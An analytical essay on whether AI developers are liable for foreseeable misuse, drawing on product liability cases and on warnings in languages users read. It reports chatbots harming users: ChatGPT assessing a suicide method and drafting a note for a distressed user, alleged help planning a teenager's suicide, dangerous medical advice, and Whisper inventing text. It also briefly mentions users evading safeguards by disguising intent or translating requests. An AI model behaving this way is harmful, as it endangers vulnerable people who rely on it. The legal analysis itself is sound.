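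After the investigation, Nabla replied that it had known about Whisper's limits. It had spent three years and $5 million training its own model from Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical audio. Nabla then ran its model on the 187 clips where Whisper had failed, and its reviewers found no invented text. This is good evidence that Nabla fixed those failures, but weaker evidence about the tool's overall error rate, because clips chosen for Whisper's mistakes cannot reveal mistakes that only Nabla's model makes. Nabla also tracks errors through clinicians' corrections and comments, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. OpenAI would therefore have had to ask Nabla for the most useful evidence about harm.

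OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was continually working to reduce such inventions. By January 2026, OpenAI was itself promoting medical note-taking. In its healthcare report, it praises Oracle Clinical Assist, which drafts doctors' visit notes using OpenAI models. OpenAI does not say there whether Whisper is one of them, but it knew by then that its models were being used for this kind of work.

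### The BBC case

OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so it had far more information. In November 2025 the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* described Viktoria, a 20-year-old Ukrainian who had moved to Poland with her mother after the Russian invasion of 2022. She was lonely and unwell, and talked to ChatGPT in Russian for up to six hours a day. In July 2025 she began discussing suicide. ChatGPT sometimes said it must not describe methods, but it also assessed one she proposed and drafted a suicide note. It did not give her emergency contacts or recommend professional help. Viktoria did not act on its advice. She showed the messages to her mother, agreed to see a psychiatrist and says her health has improved.

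Svitlana complained to OpenAI in July. The support team called the messages "absolutely unacceptable" and promised an urgent safety review that might take days or weeks. Four months later the family had received no findings, and OpenAI did not answer the BBC's questions about the review. The company said Viktoria had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that in October it had improved responses to people in distress and expanded referrals to professional help.

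This evidence alone does not show that the use of Russian was to blame. OpenAI's terms did not exclude Russian, and an American family was already suing over the death of a 16-year-old, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. To find out whether language mattered, OpenAI would have to run the same conversation in English and compare the replies. The case also shows another limit of language data, since OpenAI could not have learned from the label "Russian" that Viktoria needed a crisis line in Poland.

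OpenAI knew about the general problem as well as this complaint. In October 2025 it estimated that 1.2 million people a week, about 0.15% of its users, appeared to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. In UNN's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's involvement in the death of a teenager*, the American family's lawyer argues that the company's managers had publicly acknowledged that young people used ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. He represents one side, but a court can check what the managers said and when.

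### Three levels of knowledge

For deciding what a developer owed, it helps to sort uses into three levels.

| Level | When it applies | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Someone at the developer had information about this kind of use | Usage studies, complaints, internal messages, warnings about the use, advertising that praises it |
| Knowledge a reasonable developer would have sought | Nobody there knew, but affordable checks would have revealed the use | Deployers' public posts, fine-tuned versions, forum questions, research papers, logs that nobody examined |
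| Unforeseeable use | Affordable checks would not have revealed it | Dated records of a serious search that found nothing, and no public trace of the use before the harm |

OpenAI had actual knowledge of Viktoria's case from July 2025. It is less clear when OpenAI learned that hospitals were using Whisper. The Associated Press had informed it by October 2024, and Nabla's post suggests that a reasonable search would have found the use earlier. An example of an unforeseeable use might be connecting a storytelling model to an insulin pump, if nobody had reported trying it before a hobbyist did.

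Whether a developer could have foreseen a use can depend on how narrowly someone describes it. Meta may never have heard of a parent asking Llama 3.1 8B about malaria in Hausa, but it had warned in 2024 that unsupported languages could look supported, and by 2026 usage studies had documented parents asking chatbots about their children's health. A sensible test is whether the developer knew enough to choose a precaution. Knowing that people ask medical questions in languages it has not tested is enough to justify checking whether the model recognises an emergency in those languages, even if the developer did not foresee questions about a particular drug such as chloroquine.

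If developers were responsible only for uses they knew about, they could protect themselves by not looking, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have been safer not publishing their studies. Developers can fairly object that looking has drawbacks, above all for privacy, and a duty to read everyone's conversations would be worse than the problem. But searching for deployers' posts and fine-tuned versions involves no private data and costs little compared with training a model, so a large developer would struggle to justify skipping it. A small laboratory that releases a research model to a few hundred people could reasonably do less.

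Once a developer receives a credible incident report, it has actual knowledge of the use involved and cannot claim the next time that the use was unforeseeable.

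## When product liability law makes the seller answer for foreseeable misuse

People sued manufacturers over unintended uses of their products long before chatbots existed. Courts have disagreed about individual cases, but most hold a manufacturer responsible for uses it should reasonably have foreseen as well as those it intended. A developer sued over harm in an unsupported language would therefore need to do more than show that the language was not on its supported list.

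Product liability law in the United States differs from state to state. Many courts draw on the Restatements, which are summaries of general legal principles by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement rule binds a court only where the state has adopted it.

### From a defect to compensation

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, is the classic statement of strict liability. It makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The seller is liable even if it was careful and the injured person bought nothing from it.

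The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability followed in 1998. Its section 2 separates manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle, from defects of design and warning. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The same test applies to warnings. It resembles negligence because it compares what the seller did with what it reasonably could have done. California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, also lets plaintiffs prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

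A claim over a design or a warning usually goes through these steps:

1. The injured person shows that the design or the warnings were defective.
2. The use was one that the seller intended or should have foreseen.
3. The defect caused the injury, which would probably not have happened without it.
4. If the user was also at fault, the court decides how much that matters.

A product liability claim fails if no reasonable seller would have expected the misuse. If the misuse was careless but foreseeable, the claim usually survives, but in most states the court reduces the compensation to reflect the user's share of the blame. Some states refuse compensation to people who were mostly to blame.

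### Tyres driven above their safe speed

In January 1976 Shelby Leleux of Louisiana bought a new Mercury Cougar that could exceed 100 miles an hour. Ford had fitted it with Goodyear tyres designed and tested for only about 85. That June, Leleux was driving at 100 or more when the tread came off a rear tyre. The crash killed him and seriously injured his passenger, Floyd Dugas. Ford argued that driving so fast was misuse, but the Fifth Circuit upheld the judgment against Ford in *Lebouef v. the Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980).

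Louisiana law required a product to be reasonably safe in "normal use", which the judges read to cover every reasonably foreseeable use, even an illegal one. Ford had put a 425-horsepower engine in the car and marketed it to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to speed.

Ford warned in the owner's manual that "continuous driving over 90 mph requires using high-speed-capability tires", but did not say whether the car's own tyres qualified. Meta's warning about unlisted "strongly supported" languages in Muse Glimmer has the same gap. Ford also argued that everybody knows speeding is dangerous. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the general danger was obvious, but an ordinary driver would not have known that the tread might separate.

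Leleux had been drinking heavily, and Ford suggested he would have ignored a better warning, but the judges called this speculation. His speeding did not bar the claim either, because carelessness was not a defence to strict liability in Louisiana at the time. His family would have lost only if he had taken a risk he knew about or, in a case about warnings, should have known about. A court today would probably reduce the award.

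### Cologne poured on a candle

In 1969, 17-year-old Nancy Moran was in a Maryland basement with a friend who tried to scent a lit candle by pouring Fabergé's Tigress cologne on it, below the flame. The cologne was 82% alcohol and could ignite at 73°F, about room temperature. It flared up and burned Moran's neck and chest. The bottle had no flammability warning, though Fabergé printed one on the spray version.

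A jury awarded Nancy $27,000. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and an appeal court agreed with him because Fabergé could not have foreseen that anyone would pour cologne on a candle. In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), the Maryland Court of Appeals restored the verdict. The judges held that a maker does not have to foresee the exact accident, as long as the harm falls within a "general field of danger" that it should have anticipated. Fabergé's own staff knew that the cologne was flammable, and people commonly have both cologne and flames at home. The judges also reasoned that adding a line to a label costs so little that a maker will rarely have a good reason to omit a warning about a hidden danger.

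By the same reasoning, Meta would need to have foreseen only the general danger of medical answers in untested languages, not a question about chloroquine. The model's fluency hid that danger from users.

*Moran* was a negligence case because Maryland had not yet accepted strict liability. The one judge who dissented accepted the general principles but stressed that the manufacturers in several earlier cases had specific evidence of the misuse. One furniture-polish company, for example, knew of 32 cases in which young children had drunk its polish. An AI developer's usage studies and complaint files could provide similar evidence.

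### When misuse defeats the claim

The judges in *Moran* also discussed a 1959 case, *Katz v. Arundel*, in which the supplier won. Katz was covering his cellar's dirt floor with ready-mix concrete, and its caustic chemicals injured him because he had not protected his skin. The supplier had designed the concrete for professionals, who knew to protect themselves. The court ruled that the supplier could not have foreseen an amateur using it without that knowledge, so the case never went to a jury.

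*Katz* is the most useful of these cases to an AI developer. Meta could argue that it releases model weights for programmers, who know that they must test them, and that it cannot anticipate every untrained person who ends up using them. This argument is reasonable for a research model with a few hundred users but weaker for Llama 3.2, which Meta described as "meant to serve everyone". An unforeseeable use can also become foreseeable as a product's market grows. The Maryland Court of Appeals itself doubted in 1975 that *Katz* would still be decided the same way, because ready-mix was by then widely available to amateurs.

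It is hard to predict which misuses courts will treat as foreseeable. The judges in *Moran* noted that one court ruled a maker could not have foreseen a housewife splashing cleaning fluid into her eye, while another let a jury decide whether a paint company should have foreseen paint getting into a helper's eye.

### Why a warning may not be enough

In the tyre case, Ford could have met its duty with an adequate warning or by reducing the danger in some other way. The Restatement (Third) is stricter. Under the comments on section 2, a seller that can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design should generally do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk. Warnings do not reach everyone, and some people who read them are inattentive or have little reason to comply. An older comment on section 402A lets sellers assume that people will read and follow a warning, but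 courts differ in how much weight they give it.

Suppose the chatbot had told the mother in Hausa not to rely on it for medical advice. She would have known about the risk, but with no clinic nearby she might have taken the advice anyway. A court following the Restatement (Third) would also ask whether the deployer could have made the chatbot recognise a child who cannot drink and urge the mother to get help. If that was feasible at a reasonable cost, the warning would probably not excuse the deployer for failing to do it. If the warning had been in English, she might not have been able to read it.

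### What contract terms can and cannot do

Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), disclaimers and waivers do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for personal injury caused by a new product. The reasoning is that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to agree to a fair limit. The comments leave open whether a well-informed buyer with real bargaining power could agree to one.

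Section 18 covers harm to people, so companies can still agree between themselves who bears commercial losses. If a start-up lost customers because of its chatbot, a court might well enforce the Llama 2 licence's exclusion of lost profits against it. The same clause would do little to defeat a claim by an injured child, because the child never agreed to the licence.

A disclaimer that fails as a contract term can still matter as evidence. A prominent statement that a model has had no safety training in Hausa might show that a deployer knew what it was buying, or change what an ordinary consumer would expect. It can also hurt the developer by showing that the developer knew about the danger. Meta's 2024 warning that unsupported languages could look supported might help Meta in a dispute with a deployer that ignored the advice to test, but it might also help a family prove that Meta had foreseen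 the problem.

### The European Union's new directive

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 European rules on defective products covered software. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, does cover it, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mention AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The recitals also treat a substantial modification as a new placing on the market, so the new rules could apply to a model released before that date if its developer substantially changes it afterwards.

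A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. No contract term can exclude or limit a maker's liability to the injured person, though a court can reduce the compensation if that person was also at fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

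Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model online would normally qualify. If a company then builds that model into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. Supplying software in return for personal data can count as commercial even if the software is free of charge. Muse Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, but a court would still have to decide whether Meta gave it away as part of its business. Llama is less likely to qualify, because its licence restricts some uses and the recitals describe open-source software as freely usable.

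Developers could also argue that a wrong drug name is just bad information. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from product liability. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old rules that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes. The claimant would reply that the software that generated the drug name is the defective product, and national courts may disagree on this.

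The directive would not automatically help a family in Nigeria, because a court would first have to decide which country's law applied.

### What the families and states allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They rely partly on strict liability, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises their argument as being about what ordinary customers expect of a safe product.

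In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that anything had caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*). The company argued that he had broken the terms of service by using the chatbot while underage and for self-harm, and denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's account that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". He also accused the company of rushing the model to market without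 full testing.

These are the parties' claims, not findings. The labels in OpenAI's answer differ in legal weight. "Unauthorized" and "unintended" describe what the seller wanted, and Leleux's speeding was both. "Unforeseeable" would be a real defence if OpenAI could prove it. That looks difficult for self-harm in general, because OpenAI prohibits self-harm in its terms and designs its chatbot to suggest a crisis line, so it evidently foresaw the subject coming up. OpenAI's estimate of how many users appeared to express suicidal thoughts is weaker evidence, since it came out six months after Adam died.

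*Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026, is closer to the mother's situation because it concerns medical advice. As ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes the complaint, ChatGPT diagnosed Winters, a pastor, with a nervous-system disorder, devised a recovery plan, and repeatedly assured him that symptoms such as dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 he nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs, which his doctors attributed to long immobility after he followed the chatbot's advice. Winters alleges defective design and failure to warn, among other claims, and says that safety disclaimers became less frequent as the conversations went on.

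ArentFox Schiff cite an Oxford experiment in which people using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, although the chatbots correctly diagnosed 94% of cases when researchers supplied the full details. Users left out symptoms, and the chatbots failed to ask about them. OpenAI might argue that patients get bad advice because they describe their symptoms badly, and the experiment gives that argument some support. But incomplete questions from worried people are about as foreseeable as speeding in a sports car, so the experiment also supports an argument that a safer chatbot would ask more questions.

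Winters would still need to show that a safer design was feasible when he used the product. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, claiming 71% fewer factual problems in its health answers. That shows what the company could do by then, but it does not settle whether a safer design was feasible in 2024.

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main accusation in the October suits is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. A claim about misleading the public does not depend on whether software is a product. Such a claim could also matter if a developer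 advertised more languages than its model card listed as supported.

### What the courts have decided

The rulings so far are mostly procedural. The most important came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. After her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. The defendants argued that the app was a service, relying on what McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) call the prevailing theory that software is not a product. The federal judge disagreed in part, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in its design but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

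The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, so a jury may never test the allegations. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, says the judge also allowed claims against Google over its alleged help to Character.AI. Claims against a company that did not run the chatbot can therefore survive at least this early stage.

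In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) so that one judge could manage them together, which saves time but implies nothing about who is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion to group them covered eight suits, including Raine's, and that five of the eight were over deaths. Winters's suit joined the group later.

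In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI wanted the case to wait for a parallel one in state court. Courthouse News reports that the judge accused the company of "repeatedly" misstating the law on which court should hear the claims. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

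### Where developers have a serious defence

The argument that software is not a product has weakened, but the argument that content is not a product is still strong. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers who relied on it became critically ill, because the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot's medical advice resembles the encyclopedia's text. The *Garcia* ruling avoids this problem by separating design from expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists the chatbot's defaults, reinforcement loops and lack of safeguards as matters of design. Design and expression are hard to separate in practice, because a developer's training choices determine what the model writes.

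Developers may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that shields online companies from liability for material other people post. Judges have reached different results in cases about older platforms. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a judge used the statute to dismiss claims about fraudulent apps in Google's store, although the plaintiffs could amend their complaint. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that another judge tentatively refused to apply it to claims that TikTok had designed its app to be addictive. A chatbot's developer has a weaker defense under the statute than either company, because its own system writes the answers.

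Sellers can also raise free speech as a defence. The judge in *Garcia* declined to dismiss the case on that ground, but her ruling does not bind other courts. The issue has come up again in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The company also says it could not have known what the gunman planned. A court applying *Moran* would probably ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the general danger as well as this particular plan, but it might still treat the gunman's deliberate crime as the real cause of the deaths.

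Causation may be the hardest issue for families. Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI can point to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and to the referrals ChatGPT gave him. His parents need to show that a safer chatbot would probably have changed what happened. A court could agree that ChatGPT was badly designed and still decide they hadn't shown this.

OpenAI also claims that Adam deliberately bypassed its warnings by repeatedly disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Deliberate evasion deserves some weight, because a developer cannot stop every determined user and a person who knowingly defeats a safeguard shares responsibility for the result. But developers know that people try to get around safeguards, and if a teenager can do so with a simple excuse, that is evidence about the design.

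### Applying the doctrine to an unsupported language

There may be no ruling yet on an injury involving an AI model and a language its developer did not support, but the arguments about foreseeability would apply easily. Using a model in an unlisted language is at least as predictable as speeding, and much less blameworthy. The mother who wrote in Hausa was not disguising anything or evading a safeguard. A developer could, however, fairly blame someone who translated a request for weapon instructions into Hausa to get past a filter.

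She would have more difficulty with the distinction between design and content. A complaint that the chatbot named the wrong drug would resemble the case against the mushroom encyclopedia. Her lawyers would do better to argue that the deployer offered a chatbot that answered medical questions in Hausa, although no one had checked whether it could recognise an emergency.

The plaintiffs would also have to propose a feasible alternative. The frontier model that Oladimeji and colleagues tested did far better in Hausa than Llama 3.1 8B, but a court may not accept it as an alternative, because it could regard a small, cheap model that runs on ordinary hardware as a different kind of product. More promising alternatives are a fixed message in Hausa that lists danger signs and tells parents to go to a clinic, or the language filter that Meta suggested, though Meta could argue that a filter would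 also block useful answers.

Finally, the family would have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the child's harm. If the mother was about to leave for a clinic and stayed home because of the answer, the link is strong. If the nearest clinic was a day's journey away and chloroquine was the only drug in the house, the child might have suffered the same harm without the chatbot. The best evidence would be a record of what she asked and when, which an app running offline on her phone may not have kept.

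## Whether a warning must be in a language the user reads

Developers publish most of their warnings about unsupported languages in English, which many of the people concerned cannot read. American courts have faced the same problem in only a few cases, involving medicines, pesticides and heaters. Momsen (2016) cites two defence lawyers who complained that the case law leaves manufacturers unsure when to translate a warning. The leading decision involves a mother treating a sick child.

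### The aspirin case

In March 1986 a Californian mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby, Jorge Ramirez, three tablets of St. Joseph Aspirin for Children over two days for what seemed to be a cold. Jorge, who was less than four months old, developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that studies had linked to aspirin in children with viral infections. It left him blind, quadriplegic and severely brain-damaged. The package carried a warning about the syndrome in English, which Plough, the manufacturer, had added before federal rules required one.

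The family had evidence that Plough considered Hispanic buyers, many of whom had not learned English, an important part of its market. Plough had also advertised the aspirin in Spanish in Los Angeles and New York. According to the Los Angeles Times' *When a Warning May Not Be Enough*, the company admitted targeting Spanish speakers but said it was not doing so when Jorge fell ill.

Other facts helped Plough. Jorge's mother had not asked a doctor about the dose, as the label directed for children under two. She did not ask anyone in her household to translate the label, though some of them could have. She had not seen or heard any of the advertising, and had chosen the brand because a friend recommended it. When a hospital doctor suggested medicines without aspirin, she kept giving Jorge aspirin.

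The trial judge dismissed the case. An appeal court revived it, reasoning that a jury should decide whether an English-only label was reasonable, given that Plough knew who its customers were and had offered no evidence of what Spanish labels would cost. The California Supreme Court then ruled for Plough in *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993). It held that makers of nonprescription drugs have no duty in tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence and product liability) to warn in any language but English, because state and federal law required warnings only in English.

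### Why the court accepted English alone

Judges normally treat safety regulations as a minimum, so a company that obeys them can still be negligent. The California Supreme Court made an exception because officials regulated drug labels in great detail and had evidently thought about language. The FDA encouraged manufacturers to add other languages but did not require them. California's legislature had required translations of many other documents, so the court inferred that it had left out drug labels on purpose.

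The judges treated the standard of care as theirs to set and chose to borrow it from the regulations. In Compliance's *Duty to Warn Non-English Speaking and Reading Product Users* instead describes the ruling as finding that the regulations pre-empted the family's claim, meaning that they overrode tort law. The court's approach matters for other products because a court can borrow a standard only if one exists.

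The judges also had practical reasons. The two sides agreed that people in the United States spoke more than 148 languages. Almost any common medicine will eventually have buyers who read only one of those languages, so a duty based on foreseeability alone would push manufacturers to print warnings in all of them. Translation and printing would raise prices, and package inserts might become too bulky for buyers to find their own language. A legislature could study the costs and the number of people who would benefit, which a court is poorly equipped to do. The judges also wanted to keep warnings uniform across the country.

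The FDA's experience supported some of this caution. The agency had once required prescription drug manufacturers to supply Spanish leaflets to doctors and pharmacists who asked for them. It found that manufacturers had trouble getting accurate translations, and in 1982 it dropped the leaflet requirement altogether.

Groups supporting the family proposed a narrower rule that would require a company to warn only in the languages it advertised in. This would have excluded most of the 148 languages. The judges acknowledged that California already had similar rules for other transactions, but concluded that this only showed the legislature could write one for drugs if it wished. Their argument was about who should make the rule, and they largely did not address the proposal's merits.

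The court left open the possibility that a company could be liable if its foreign-language advertising misled people about a product's risks and they could not read the accurate English warning. Justice Mosk agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress this point. In his view, a Spanish advertisement that praises a drug's benefits is misleading unless the company also takes reasonable steps to warn Spanish readers of the risks before they use the drug. A line in Spanish on the label telling people to read a Spanish leaflet inside before taking the drug might be enough, and the advertisement would not have to contain the full warning.

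No other judge signed Mosk's opinion, and the main ruling still stands. Advocate's *When that which is supposed to heal, does more harm than good*, a 2020 article for California trial lawyers, cites that ruling as the rule for drug labels. But the court expressly declined to rule on other products, symbols and pictures, or employers' duties to workers who do not speak English. A developer could cite *Ramirez* for its reasoning, but the case does not decide what developers owe chatbot users.

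### Workers who could not read the label

Some courts have been more sympathetic to users when a manufacturer should have known that many of them would struggle to read its label. In August 1959, two farmhands from Puerto Rico died after a day of spreading parathion, a highly poisonous insecticide, on a Massachusetts farm. One could read a little English and the other could read none. The label described the danger accurately and at length, and the US Department of Agriculture had reviewed and registered the product.

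A jury nevertheless found the warning inadequate, and the First Circuit upheld the verdict in *Hubbard-Hall Chemical Company v. Charles L. Silverman* (1965). The judges thought the jury could reasonably conclude that the manufacturer should have expected farm labourers with limited reading ability to use the dust, and that the label needed a skull and crossbones or a similar symbol. The farmer testified that he had told the men they could die without masks and protective coats, but the jury was free to disbelieve him because the families were suing him as well.

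The First Circuit did not accept the government's approval as a defence. Approval allowed the company to ship the product between states, but state negligence law could require more. Courts usually treat regulation this way, though *Ramirez* did not. A skull symbol was also easier to require than a translated warning, because it takes up little space and nobody has to choose among 148 languages. The California judges doubted that symbols could convey the more complicated warnings that medicines need.

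Armando Campos, a Portuguese immigrant in New Jersey, could not read any language. He fitted truck tyres onto rims made by Firestone and inflated them inside a steel safety cage. Firestone had given his employer manuals and a wall chart of written precautions. In November 1978 Campos saw part of a rim coming loose, reached into the cage to disconnect the air hose, and suffered severe injuries when the assembly exploded.

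In *Campos v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1984), the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided that Firestone had a duty to warn Campos, and that symbols might have been appropriate because many people in such jobs did not read English. But it set aside the jury's $255,000 award and ordered a new trial on whether the missing warning had caused the accident. Campos had injured himself in the same way six years earlier, and his own expert thought that a picture would have helped only a little because Campos had reached in by instinct.

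A deployer could put a warning symbol beside every answer in a language in which nobody has tested the chatbot. People who cannot read the terms of service might understand that they should be careful. But the symbol would be a poor substitute for a sentence in Hausa, because a mother in Nigeria could not learn from a symbol that a child who cannot drink needs urgent care.

### Advertising in the reader's language

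One day in August 1988, two brothers from Nicaragua were using boiled linseed oil on a cutting table at a factory in Florida. Rags soaked in this oil can catch fire by themselves, and the factory's owner blamed the rags for a fire there that day. The oil's label warned of the danger in English, without symbols. One brother could not read English, and the other could read some of the words but had trouble understanding them. Both testified that they would have found out more if the label had carried a warning in Spanish.

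In *Stanley Industries, Inc. v. WM Barr & Co., Inc* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to dismiss the negligence claim against W.M. Barr, the manufacturer of an oil sold by Home Depot. The court left a jury to decide whether the oil's warning should have included Spanish or symbols. Home Depot advertised regularly on Spanish-language television and radio and in a Spanish-language newspaper, and had arranged bilingual instructions for at least 40 other products.

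The advertising mattered as evidence of whom the sellers expected to use their products. It could hardly have influenced the brothers, because their managers had bought the oil and one of the advertisements the judge relied on was due to appear three days after the fire. In *Ramirez*, by contrast, the judges gave Plough's advertising little weight, partly because Jorge's mother had never seen it.

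The judge in *Stanley* only allowed a trial on whether the warnings had to be in Spanish, though people often cite the case as if it had required them to be. *In Compliance* reports that a jury found for Home Depot in November 1993. Three days before the verdict, Home Depot reportedly asked many of its suppliers to put Spanish on all their warning labels. In 2007 another federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim about an English-only ladder label and called *Stanley* an "isolated precedent".

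Lilybet Farias's case tested the limits of *Stanley*. Farias was born in Cuba and read very little English. When her central heating failed in February 2009, a Home Depot employee in Miami told her in Spanish where to find the last two propane heaters. The box and manual carried English warnings against using them in the home. Farias relied on the pictures, which showed people using the heater in places such as a warehouse and a garage, and concluded that it was safe indoors. The heater in her living room set the house on fire, and her insurer paid her $305,060.86.

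In *Farias v. Mr. Heater, Inc*, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that the heater's sellers had no duty to warn in Spanish. He also criticised Farias for not asking anyone to explain words such as "warning", which she recognised. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in *Lilybet Farias v. Mr. Heater, Inc* (2012). It asked whether the warnings would alert a reasonable person, not whether they had alerted Farias, and found the English text and the pictures clear enough. It distinguished *Stanley* because Farias had no evidence that anyone had marketed the heater through Spanish-language media. Home Depot's policy of asking for bilingual packaging did not count as such evidence.

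The outcome was harsh, since the shop had served her in Spanish and so knew that at least one customer needed it. Even Greg Cesarano, who represented the winning manufacturer, told the legal news service BNA that a company may well have a duty to a market it specifically targets. His firm's article, Carlton Fields' *Does Florida Recognize a Duty to Warn in Spanish*, notes that no Florida state court had imposed a duty to warn in Spanish. Federal judges applying Florida law decided all the cases on this question.

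A court following these cases would look at how a deployer promoted its chatbot. If the firm in the Nigerian example had advertised on Hausa radio, its position would resemble Home Depot's in *Stanley*. If it had advertised only in English, it would cite *Farias* in its defense, even though its chatbot had held a conversation in Hausa. Courts use advertising as a clue to which customers a seller expects, but a deployer's chatbot logs are better evidence because they show which languages customers use.

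### How legislatures choose the languages

In *Ramirez* the California Supreme Court listed the ways the state's legislature had decided when people are entitled to material in another language. One was a numerical threshold, which requires an organisation to translate a document once speakers of a language make up a certain share of the people it affects. The threshold was 1% for a statement of nursing-home patients' rights, 3% for certain ballot materials, 5% for notices about aerial pesticide spraying and 10% for family planning pamphlets.

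Thresholds are predictable, but which languages they cover depends on the population they are applied to. A 1% threshold across ChatGPT's 800 million regular users would exclude any language with fewer than 8 million of those users. The same threshold applied only to users in northern Nigeria would almost certainly include Hausa. A developer would also need a reliable count of its users by language, which it may not have.

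The legislature also tied disclosure to the language of the sale. Someone who offers to help a homeowner avoid foreclosure must write the contract in the language they mainly used to describe the service or negotiate. Door-to-door sellers must likewise use the language of their sales pitch. These rules prevent a seller from winning a customer's trust in Spanish and then putting the unwelcome terms in English. Sellers also don't have to predict which languages customers will speak, because the rules only require a language the seller has already used.

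The rule suits an app that its deployer promotes in Hausa, but it is less clear how it should apply to an app that answers in Hausa only because the model's training data included some Hausa text. A door-to-door seller decides to speak Spanish, whereas the deployer may never have thought about Hausa. Still, the deployer can block a language, so once it knows that people use its app in Hausa, it is also making a decision if it leaves Hausa available.

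Federal drug law has a stricter version of the same idea. Under *Drugs; prominence of required label statements* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the required information must appear in English, except on drugs distributed solely in Puerto Rico or in a territory where another language predominates. If the label contains any "representation in a foreign language", all the required information must appear in that language too. A manufacturer that advertises a benefit in Spanish on the box therefore cannot list the risks only in English.

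The drawback is that a manufacturer that adds one helpful line in Spanish may have to translate everything, so it may leave the line out. The California Supreme Court noticed this problem and suggested that a short note telling people to have the label translated might not count as a "representation". A similar rule for chatbots would need a clear exception for emergency messages. Otherwise, a deployer might hesitate to tell a parent in Hausa to go to a clinic, because it would then have to translate its entire terms of service.

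In the European Union, sellers generally have to provide safety information in the language of the country where they sell. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires medicine labels to be in an official language of that country, as specified by its government. Manufacturers may add other languages if they give the same information in each. Regulators can grant exceptions for some medicines, but patients may still get a translation. The European Medicines Agency's *Labelling exemption requests under article 63 of Directive 2001/83/EC* records that in 2019 the maker of the medicine Mepsevii obtained an exemption for its carton and leaflet on the understanding that each patient would receive a printed leaflet in the local language.

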